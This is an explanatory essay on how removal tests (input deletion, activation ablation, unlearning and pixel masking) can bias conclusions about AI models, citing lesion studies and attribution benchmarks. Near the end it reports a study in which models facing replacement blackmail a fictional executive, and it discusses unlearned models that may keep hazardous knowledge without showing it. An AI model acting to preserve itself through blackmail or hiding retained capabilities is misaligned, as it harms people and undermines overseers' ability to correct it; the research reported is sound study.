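# How the intervention biases tests of unlearning, ablation and capability removal

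## How can removing something mislead a test of what it did?

Researchers often study an AI model by deleting part of its input, switching off one of its internal components, or training it to lose a body of knowledge, and then drawing a conclusion from how its behaviour changes. These removal tests also inform practical judgements, such as whether a developer has really removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They can mislead because the removal can also confuse the model, leave it clues, or unintentionally damage other abilities, and any of these side effects can be mistaken for the effect under study.

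Many models accept images along with text, and developers rate them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One way to test how much a score depends on the images is to delete them and ask the same questions again. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with six benchmarks and four models that were near the frontier in late 2025. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. An obvious reading is that the images account for only 20–30% of the score.

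The team then deleted the pictures in a second way, with a prompt that told the model, GPT-5.1, that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. The model was less accurate than under silent deletion on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher under silent deletion in 23 subjects, higher with the second prompt in 5, and the same in 2. So how much the pictures seem to matter depends on how the prompt handles their absence. Benchmark builders have used the guessing version to weed out questions that need no picture, and Asadi and colleagues think it misses many of them. They suspect that silent deletion lets the model exploit hidden patterns in the questions. But the second prompt both admitted that the image was missing and asked for a guess, so we can't tell from the comparison which change lowered the score.

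### One argument, three verdicts

Every removal test has the same skeleton: remove X, observe a change in Y (usually a score), conclude something about X.

Sometimes the conclusion is that a feature matters, where the feature may be part of the input or something inside the model. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Ablation means overwriting part of an activation while the model runs. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for example, researchers wanted to know whether one direction in the space of activations governs which language a model writes in. They replaced each activation h with

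$$h' = h - ((h - \mu)^{\top} d)\,d$$

where d is the direction (with length one) and μ is an average activation. The formula resets the activation's position along d to the average and leaves everything at right angles to d alone. If the output changes, the direction mattered, or so the argument runs.

Other tests are used to decide whether a capability is gone, or whether unlearning worked. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has or shows chosen knowledge. Most methods for language models do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In the standard terms, used by Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, the forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should stay. Whether a capability is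 gone depends on what the model can still do, but successful unlearning requires more, because the influence of the forget set must have disappeared while that of the retain set remains.

Researchers often score both claims with multiple-choice questions. With four options, guessing earns 25%. Feng and colleagues cite a result in which unlearning cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. The drop could mean that the model forgot nearly everything, but it could also mean that the model became bad at lettered options, or that it still has the knowledge and no longer shows it. Relearning tests check for this last possibility by fine-tuning the model to see what comes back. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also argues that output scores alone can overstate unlearning, and that the proper comparison is a model retrained without the forget set.

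### What the inference needs

The philosopher James Woodward has spelled out when a manipulation licenses a causal conclusion. According to Woodward, in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, changing C shows that C causes E only if any resulting change in E comes about through C and not in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives his fuller version, which puts four requirements on an intervention on X meant to test its effect on Y:

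- The intervention alone sets the value of X.
- It does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

A placebo effect violates the second requirement. Suppose a drug does nothing, but patients recover faster because someone gave them a pill. Taking the drug is then correlated with faster recovery, even though the experimenter decided who took it, but the drug isn't the cause.

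Philosophers call an intervention of this kind "fat-handed", after a hand too thick to move one thing without knocking others. Scheines shows in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* that an intervention which acts directly on the outcome invalidates the inference. If the intervention acts through a third variable Z, a researcher who can measure Z may still be able to make the test valid by comparing cases in which Z is the same. This might work for an ablation that makes a model's text generally less fluent, provided that fluency captures the whole disturbance.

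Whether an intervention is "fat-handed", meaning that it affects the outcome other than through its target X, also depends on what X is. Setting a component's activation to zero is a clean intervention on that activation. But researchers usually draw conclusions about the information the component carries, and zeroing both deletes that information and gives later layers a value they may never have received before.

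It helps to write the observed change as a sum:

$$S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}} = L + P$$

When a procedure removes X, the change in the score S is L + P, where L is the effect of losing X and P is the effect of everything else the procedure did. The test measures this sum, but the verdict is about L. If P is negative, X looks more important than it is, and if P is positive, X looks less important than it is. Woodward adds up causal paths the same way in a linear example. Neural networks aren't linear and the terms can interact, so the equation is more a way to keep track of the effects than a law.

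### Five ways to get it wrong

Distribution shift occurs when the removal gives a model inputs or activations unlike those in its training. This may have happened with the deleted pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that training data never contain cases where the image is missing, so the model fills in a likely picture from the question. For ablation, the informal guide *how to think about activation patching* recommends checking whether performance broke because the researcher found the right circuit or "for boring reasons like throwing the model off distribution".

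Cue leakage occurs when a removal leaves behind or adds information about the right answer. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays deleted. The model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions, so the wording must have revealed a good deal about the answers. When researchers mask part of an image, the shape of the mask can also reveal information about the answer.

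Information injection happens when a test puts knowledge into the model through fine-tuning data or prompts. It is one of Feng and colleagues' main criticisms of unlearning evaluations, because the model may relearn old knowledge from a test meant to uncover it.

Collateral damage is the loss of abilities other than the target. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) ablated a direction through which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, which removed nearly all of the influence in each of 19 models. In 14 of them, 91–98% of yes-or-no answers to standalone questions stayed the same, but in the small model Qwen3-0.6B only 30% did. Measuring only the targeted influence would not have revealed this difference, because the ablation removed it equally well in both cases. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) lists the corresponding failure as over-unlearning, which damages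 nearby material that should have stayed. Broad benchmarks can miss this kind of damage.

Compensation happens when other parts of a system take over the function of the missing one. In the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* recounts how animals that permanently lose either one have only temporary trouble, while those that lose both have a lasting deficit. Someone who removed them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Here the intervention may fully satisfy Woodward's condition. L really is small, but that doesn't prove that X normally contributes nothing.

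| Side effect | False verdict it tends to produce | Can it go the other way? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | "This feature matters" or "the capability is gone" | Yes. A model that fills the gap with a plausible guess can hide its reliance on what is missing. |
| Cue leakage | "This feature doesn't matter" | Yes, if the cue points to a wrong answer. |
| Information injection | "The capability is still there" or "unlearning failed" | Seldom. The test material would have to teach wrong answers or refusals. |
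| Collateral damage | "The capability is gone" or "unlearning worked" | Yes. Damage to a habit of refusing can raise a score. |
| Compensation | "This feature doesn't matter" | Hardly, when only one part is removed. |

### Sham controls

Researchers who destroy brain tissue to see what it does have long faced this problem. Their standard answer is the sham control, which repeats every step of the intervention except removing the target. In *A subcortical circuit linking the cerebellum to the basal ganglia*, a study of young zebra finches, one group had an electrode lowered into the cerebellum and a current passed through it to destroy tissue. The sham group had the same surgery and electrode placement, but no current. The change in the sham group is an estimate of P, and subtracting it from the change in the other group gives an estimate of L. If a score fell by 30 points after the real removal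 and by 20 after the sham, losing the target would account for only 10 points.

Surgery itself can have a large effect on behavior. *Undirected singing rate as a non-invasive tool for welfare monitoring* reports on zebra finches with lesions outside the classical song system. The birds sang at 54% of their earlier rate the day after surgery and at 91% ten days later. Without a control for the effect of surgery, almost any part of the brain would seem to have a role in singing.

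A sham controls only for the steps it repeats, though. An electrode without current can't show what the current does to nerve fibres that pass through the target. Crude lesions often cut such fibres, and *A robust role for motor cortex* describes how this led researchers to use toxins that kill the cell bodies in an area but spare the fibres. They had to improve the removal itself because no sham would have helped.

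For ablation in AI models, the nearest thing to a sham is to remove some other direction. This control can support a finding or undermine it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), researchers took 25 prompts on which a model gave a false answer and, by their classification, suppressed the true one. Removing the direction tied to the false word corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse. Removing the direction tied to the true word changed 12 outputs and corrected none, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the corrections. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers induced artificial "lesions" that made models write as if they had a language disorder. In one set of nine lesions, removing the direction tied to the lesion undid all nine. But eight were also undone by at least one of three random removals, and six by all three. Removing the lesion's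 own direction also damaged the language of intact models. The apparent cure was therefore partly, perhaps mostly, general disruption.

### When two removals of the same thing disagree

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found a case that an ordinary sham control doesn't detect. They compared temporarily silencing a brain area with permanently destroying it, using skills already known to survive its destruction.

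Rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats trained this way could still do it after losing motor cortex. Researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, alternating with days of saline injections as a control. The rats performed much worse under the drug, even though the researchers estimated that it reached much less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days later, it performed as well as before.

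The songbird experiments show that the result can depend on how something is removed. A brain nucleus called Nif sends excitatory signals to the nucleus HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five zebra finches with Nif destroyed resumed singing two days after surgery, and their songs were close to the originals. Five others had Nif silenced with an injection of the drug muscimol. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but produced something like the babble of a young bird. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so neither the injection itself nor leakage of the drug into HVC explains the change in song.

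The team then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. The main analysis uses the four birds, out of 11, that lost more than 80% of the nucleus. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the songs in the first hours were badly degraded. The song had reliably recovered by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC had recovered by the third. So permanent removal had done the same harm as temporary removal. Earlier studies missed it because surgery usually keeps birds from singing for a day or two, which is how long the recovery takes.

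Otchy and colleagues conclude that HVC needs background excitation from Nif to work normally, but no information from Nif about the song. They call this role "permissive", as opposed to "instructive". When the input is removed, HVC stops working normally until its neurons adjust their own excitability, even though it can function without Nif. A simulated chain of neurons reproduced this recovery, though the team could not exclude other mechanisms. In the rats, they did not record from the areas downstream.

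*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* warns that recovery after a lesion may mean either that the area was never directly involved or that another area took over. Here the evidence favours the first explanation. Both skills came back in each animal's own distinctive form without any practice, and the birds' HVC returned to its old pattern of activity instead of developing a new one.

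The off-site injection could not have exposed the problem, because the disturbance came from silencing Nif, not from the needle or the drug. An ablation inside an AI model resembles the temporary silencing more than the lesion. It cuts off an input that later layers have always had. Because the weights stay fixed during the run, those layers cannot adjust to the loss as HVC did over two days.

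## When part of an input is masked, what else changes the score?

Masking part of an input can disturb a network as much as silencing one of its components. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, because deleting pixels is a standard way to check explanations of what a classifier does.

A feature attribution method explains a classifier's answer by scoring how much each pixel contributed to it, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Many such methods exist, and it is hard to choose between them because we don't know which pixels actually mattered to the classifier.

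A deletion test is meant to evaluate an attribution method without knowing in advance which pixels matter. Researchers rank the pixels of each image by the method's scores, paint over the top 10%, and measure the classifier's accuracy, then repeat with larger fractions. If accuracy falls steeply, the method seems to have found the pixels that mattered.

Accuracy can fall just as steeply when the masked pixels are chosen at random. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, an image classifier that gets 76.68% of test images right on the ImageNet benchmark. When they painted over 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained a new copy of the network on images masked this way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and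 the original network failed mainly because it had never been trained on images like these.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they:

1. scored every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as the test set;
2. replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour;
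3. trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images;
4. repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

They compared the methods with two controls that ignore the classifier altogether: a random ranking, and a simple filter that picks out edges.

In a toy problem, the generated data had 16 features, only four of them informative. The test used the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first in line for removal. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

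On real images, some popular methods did worse than a random ranking. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, the retrained network's accuracy fell to 63.53% using the random ranking, but only to 66.75% using plain gradients, 68.20% using integrated gradients and 70.38% using guided backpropagation. All three methods also did worse than the random ranking at this level on a dataset of birds and a dataset of food. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better. Applied to gradients, they lowered accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively.

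But ROAR no longer tests the network that the explanation was about. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces and ignores their paws. A good explanation highlights the face, so the researchers delete the face from the images. A new network trained on the edited images learns to use the paws instead, accuracy barely falls, and the explanation scores badly even though it was correct. ROAR measures whether the data still contain anything that some network could use, rather than what the original network uses. An appendix to *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a rival way of producing explanations, makes the same point.

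Retraining shrinks P, the part of the sum L + P that comes from the side effect of unfamiliar images, but it also replaces the original network's L with the retrained network's.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant cue is gone. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This seems right in most cases, but it doesn't help with the methods that failed, because they produced too small a drop in accuracy, and a small drop is ambiguous.

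### Crosswords and missing words

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet pictures. As more squares went black, the classifier ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the picture gone, its predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were blacked out first.

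When black squares cover parts of a photograph, a network may label it "crossword puzzle". The label is understandable, which suggests that the network is classifying the mask as part of the picture rather than just being confused by it. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

The bias can leave a deletion test unable to distinguish a network's own explanations from random ones. LIME is an explanation method that switches regions of an image off and on and scores each region by the effect. The team ran a deletion test on ResNet-50 with four sets of explanations: LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 itself, of the same architecture trained from a different random initialization, and of a quite different architecture, plus a random set. Deleting regions according to each set changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate. LIME's explanations also depended on the colour used to fill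 the switched-off regions. When the team repeated LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and handles each as a separate item, called a token, with a label for its position. Researchers can therefore leave a token out instead of blackening the patch. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept its original answer or gave a related one even with large parts of the image missing. The deletion test then put the explanations in a sensible order, with the network's own explanations first, its twin's second, and the other two having little effect. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out also restored a sensible order, but the test then applied to the newly trained network rather than the original.

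Words are easier to take out than pixels, yet Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found the same trouble with text. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify sentences, and compared five ways to remove a word. One can cut it out, replace it with a special MASK token, set its vector to zero, block the model's attention to it, or average over likely substitutes. The team removed the same randomly chosen words each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the way of removing them. Blocking attention and the MASK token did the least damage. For BERT on a sentiment benchmark, zeroing the vector cost up to 10.45 points more than the MASK token. (Deleting instructions or reasoning from a chatbot's prompt raises further problems, since the deletion can change the task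 itself.)

Their remedy is to train on masked text as well. Each example appeared twice in its batch, once in full and once with at least half of its words removed at random, under the same label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on masked text by as much as 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

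Training models with masked text also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the team searched at random for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing them lowered the confidence of ordinary models by 55.78 points, but that of models trained with masked text by only 31.62. Perhaps, then, over 40% of the apparent importance came from the strangeness of masked text. But the models trained with masked text may also have learned to answer from fewer words, which would make their confidence fall less for a different reason.

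Hase and colleagues take the unusual view that the problem is how people interpret the result. For a given trained model, they point out, confidence clearly fell because the words were replaced. Asking what the model would have done if masked text had been familiar is asking about a different model. But the result still doesn't mean what people take it to mean. Imagine a BERT model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain its rating of "awful", the test replaces the word with MASK and compares the two ratings. MASK never occurred in this training, so its rating depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. The measured importance of "awful" then depends on those accidents too, which readers of the explanation don't expect.

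### What the mask gives away

Retraining on masked images deals with unfamiliarity, but the network can then learn to use the masks themselves as cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how this cue leakage affects the score.

Let C be the correct class of an image and M the mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks the removed pixels. Let x′ be the altered image, made by removing the most important pixels and filling the gaps. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A vertical bar means "given", so I(C;M|x′) is the number of bits by which knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about the class for someone who already has the altered image.

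The accuracy that a retrained network can reach depends on I(x′;C). For two equally likely classes, the best possible accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{1 + I(x';C)}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}\big(1 - I(x';C)\big)$$

where H₂⁻¹ converts an amount of remaining uncertainty, in bits, into the accuracy (between 50% and 100%) that goes with it. Zero bits of information mean 50% accuracy and one bit means 100%.

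The altered image and the mask together hold a certain amount of information about the class. We can count it by starting with the image and adding what the mask contributes, or by starting with the mask and adding what the image contributes. Both counts must give the same total:

$$I(x';C) + I(C;M \mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M)$$

Moving one term to the other side gives the identity of Rong and colleagues:

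$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

- Feature information is what the altered image adds about the class once the mask is known. The test is supposed to measure this.
- Mask information is what the shape and position of the mask give away by themselves.
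- The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone looking at the altered image. If the gaps are obvious, the image already shows the mask, the mitigator is zero, and all the mask information ends up in the score.

Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If both sides are equally likely, the class carries one bit of information. A perfect explanation marks exactly the object, and the researchers replace those pixels with flat grey. The feature information is 0, because the remaining pixels add nothing to what the mask reveals. The mask information is 1, because the grey patch is always where the object was. The mitigator is 0, because the patch is visible in the image. The outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network can classify every image correctly from the position of the patch. Since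 the test rewards a fall in accuracy, the perfect explanation gets the lowest possible score.

If the researchers fill the hole so well that nobody can tell where it was, the mask would supply the whole missing bit, so the mitigator is 1. The outcome is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which means the network can only guess and the explanation gets the correct score.

The names of the terms can mislead. For example, a useless explanation might mark a few blank pixels in the left corner when the object is on the left, and in the right corner when it is on the right. Deleting those pixels leaves the object in plain view, but the feature information is 0 because the mask already reveals the class. The identity shows how a mask can contaminate a score, but its terms don't cleanly separate what the features contribute from what the mask leaks.

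To measure how much real masks reveal about an image's category, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. With masks from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to identify which pixels of an altered image were filler. With flat filling it made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

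A retrained network could therefore have scored nearly 80% from the masks alone. The scores suggest that the networks in the test did so, but don't prove it. Researchers also run deletion tests in the opposite order, removing the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good explanation should keep accuracy high. Leakage raises accuracy in both orders, so it makes an explanation look worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first and better when the least relevant are. With flat filling, the noise-averaged version of integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods in the first kind of test and top in the second.

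### Filling the gap

If masks leak because the gaps are visible, the obvious thing to try is a less visible filling. Rong and colleagues use one that they call noisy linear imputation:

1. Assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, which adds up to 1.
2. Write down one such equation for every missing pixel. Where a neighbour survives, insert its value. Where a neighbour is missing too, leave it as an unknown.
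3. Solve all the equations together, so that the colours at the edge of a gap blend smoothly across it.
4. Add a little random noise. Without it, a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

They then checked whether different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and Food-101, a set of larger photographs.

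| Agreement between | CIFAR-10, flat filling | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, flat filling | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and unretrained tests, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and unretrained tests, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

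On CIFAR-10, retraining no longer changes the ranking much, so Rong and colleagues recommend skipping it. They call the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Two tests can rank explanations the same way but give very different effect sizes. The classifier's accuracy on full images is 84.5%. Deleting the top 50% of pixels, as ranked by the noise-averaged version of integrated gradients, and filling them with a flat value lowers it to 74.95% with retraining and 14.67% without. With noisy linear imputation, accuracy is 67.52% with retraining and 45.63% without. The apparent loss ranges from about 10 points to about 70, even though the explanation and the share of pixels deleted are the same in all four cases. The better filling narrows the gap between the retrained and unretrained scores from 60 points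 to 22. ROAD is thus more useful for comparing explanations than for measuring how heavily a classifier relied on what was deleted.

On Food-101 without retraining, the agreement between removal orders disappeared when the team switched to the better filling. They point out that the methods scored very close together on this dataset, so small differences could reorder them. They also doubt that the two orders should agree perfectly, because a method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

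Blending partly restores what the test was meant to delete, because it fills gaps with an average of neighbouring pixels, which are very similar in CIFAR-10 (their correlation is 0.89). The problem is worse when the deleted pixels are scattered. More realistic filling can restore even more. Rong and colleagues tried a generative network, which hid the mask better than averaging did, but it added new patterns to a dog's body and did poorly when too many pixels were missing.

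### Carrying the mask through the network

A transformer can skip a patch, but a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole image and needs a value at every position. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduced layer masking, a way to make such a network ignore a region without retraining it.

Before each filtering layer, the method erases everything in the masked region, then fills a narrow strip along the region's edge with averages of the visible values next to it. This keeps the filters from reacting to a hard edge that isn't part of the picture. After the layer, the method updates the mask, marking a position as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. Near the end, where the network would normally average over all positions, the method averages over only the visible ones.

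With half of the picture removed in random squares, ResNet-50 still got more than 70% of ImageNet right under layer masking. Averaged over all fractions removed, accuracy under black paint was 18% when squares were removed at random and 34% when the most important squares went first, so random deletion did more harm than deleting what mattered. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that scattered black squares look like a maze, while important squares tend to lie together. Under layer masking, removing the important squares did more harm, as it should, with an average accuracy of 48% compared with 58% for random squares.

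They also built something close to a sham control for the mask's shape. If you paint over a pair of sunglasses along the outline, the object is gone but a sunglasses-shaped patch remains. So they cut each mask into quarters and moved these to opposite corners, which keeps the painted area about the same but destroys the outline. The control isn't perfect, because the moved pieces uncover part of the object, but they uncover the same part under every masking method, so the methods can still be compared fairly. Of the masking methods, layer masking gave on average the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped mask and the highest with the broken one, which suggests that the network used the outline least under layer masking.

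When an object was covered with black or grey paint, the outline of the paint helped the network to recognise things like sunglasses and obelisks. For some other classes, the paint made recognition harder. The network often labelled a prairie grouse covered with black paint as "black grouse". Training with grey patches made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to grey paint in general, but the outline still helped it recognise classes such as sunglasses.

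Leaving out a transformer's tokens removes whole patches, so the mask can't follow an object's outline. It also doesn't hide the gap completely, because each remaining token has a position label. A network retrained on incomplete images could in principle learn from the pattern of missing positions.

### Checking the tests themselves

Two tests can agree and both be wrong, so Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, checked deletion tests against a ranking of explanations that they knew in advance. They took explanations from an established method and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. If the original explanation was any good, every noisier version should be worse. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, more noise should mean a smaller fall in accuracy, so the correct rank correlation between the noise level and the fall in accuracy is −1.

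They also tried this on CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of CIFAR, using GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image. The plain deletion test scored 0.81 and ROAR scored 0.99, which is almost exactly the wrong order. Mask leakage could explain ROAR's failure, since a clean explanation traces the object and noise breaks up the trace. The plain test may have failed because scattered holes look stranger to a classifier than one large hole.

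The F-Fidelity test first fine-tunes the classifier on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, up to a fixed share of the image. Because these pixels are chosen independently of any explanation, the classifier can't learn from them what the explanations of each class look like. The test uses the same fine-tuned copy for every attribution method. To test an explanation, it removes only a random selection of the highlighted pixels, and never more than the share of the image used in fine-tuning. If that share is 10% and the explanation highlights 40% of the image, it removes at most a quarter of the highlighted pixels.

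On CIFAR-100, F-Fidelity scored −0.60 for GradCAM, which is far better than ROAR but not perfect, and −1.00 for a second attribution method. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scored −1.00 for both methods. However, it still tests a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, not the original. The sunglasses example also shows that training with unrelated masks doesn't necessarily stop a network from using an outline, although removing a random selection of pixels should blur the outline.

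Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer another reason why popular methods did worse than random under ROAR. Attribution scores can be negative, meaning that a pixel counts against the answer. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels are removed last, and these often lie on the object. For example, a patch of feathers might raise the classifier's score for "kite" but raise its score for "vulture" more, which lowers the probability of "kite" and gives the patch a negative attribution. After ROAR has removed 90% of the pixels, the feathers are still there, and a new network can learn to recognise kites by them.

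Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores avoids this. Hooker and colleagues had already seen a hint of the benefit when they squared the scores, which gives the same ranking. The simple methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random.

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels, removes the rest, and retrains only the classifier's last layer. Because the other layers stay frozen, the result still depends on the original network, and the test runs about 100 times faster than with full retraining. On three small datasets, ROAR rated all three attribution methods below random, while the tests that keep the top pixels always ranked integrated gradients first.

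They count this as a success because theory favours integrated gradients. But on the transformer SwinT, integrated gradients did hardly better than a random ranking, and they conclude that the method failed. This is inconsistent, because they treat theory as the standard for judging the test only when the two agree. Their test also keeps the top pixels, and in that setup a mask that leaks information about the class can raise an explanation's score. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much of the score could come from this leak.

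Researchers also disagree about what should replace the masked pixels, and the same question arises when they switch off components inside a network. Rong and colleagues want a filling that cannot be detected. Cai and colleagues object that most attribution methods measure a pixel's contribution against a baseline, often a black image, so a test that uses a different filling can be biased. When the baseline is black, a black patch avoids this mismatch, but it is also the easiest filling for a network to detect.

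## What do tests that delete or rewrite text in a prompt measure?

Researchers also edit the prompts of language models. These edits can change the task as well as make the input unfamiliar. Some tests alter a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Others alter benchmark questions to see whether the model reasons or merely recalls answers.

### Editing written reasoning

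Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it helps explain a model's behaviour only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They edited the reasoning in four ways:

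- They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer at once.
- They had a second model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there.
- They paraphrased the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced all of it with dots.

Truncating the reasoning changed about 44% of answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only about 2% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, averaged over the cut points. Inserting mistakes changed more answers than truncation did on all eight sets. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model relied heavily on its reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

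But a model that normally uses its written reasoning can still give the same answer when that reasoning is truncated. On ARC Easy, the model got 96% right with no written reasoning, so it could compensate for the missing text by reaching the answer another way.

The model can also recover deleted information from the remaining text. In one of the AQuA questions, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find what share of the whole population has at least four. The model restates the percentages, then multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. If a researcher deletes the restatement, both numbers still appear in the multiplication. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits this kind of recovery by corrupting a step and cutting everything after it. The model can still draw on the question,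 though, or on what it learned in training.

Inserting a mistake replaces a true sentence with a false one, so a changed answer may only show that the model can be misled. The model also regenerates the rest of its reasoning with some randomness, so a few answers would probably change even without a mistake. A sham control would keep the original sentence and have the model continue from the same point.

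### Text the model would not have written

A model normally continues from its own words, but after an edit it has to continue from an argument that stops halfway or a sentence it would have been unlikely to write. Lanham and colleagues found that long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two question sets, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such text.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of inserting foreign sentences into a model's reasoning with those of inserting sentences the model wrote itself. In the main scenario, a model working for a fictional company learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The team inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the reasoning. Some were handwritten or came from a different context. For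 the others, the team had the model continue many times from the same point and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

The foreign sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed, while the models' own sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar when the team chose insertion points at random. So unfamiliar text can make reasoning look less important than it is, whereas black squares made pixels look more important.

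The comparison is imperfect because a sentence written for its context may also contain more information about that context. The immediate effects also differed less. The models' own sentences changed the plan within the next few words in 67% of blackmail cases, compared with 62–65% for the foreign sentences.

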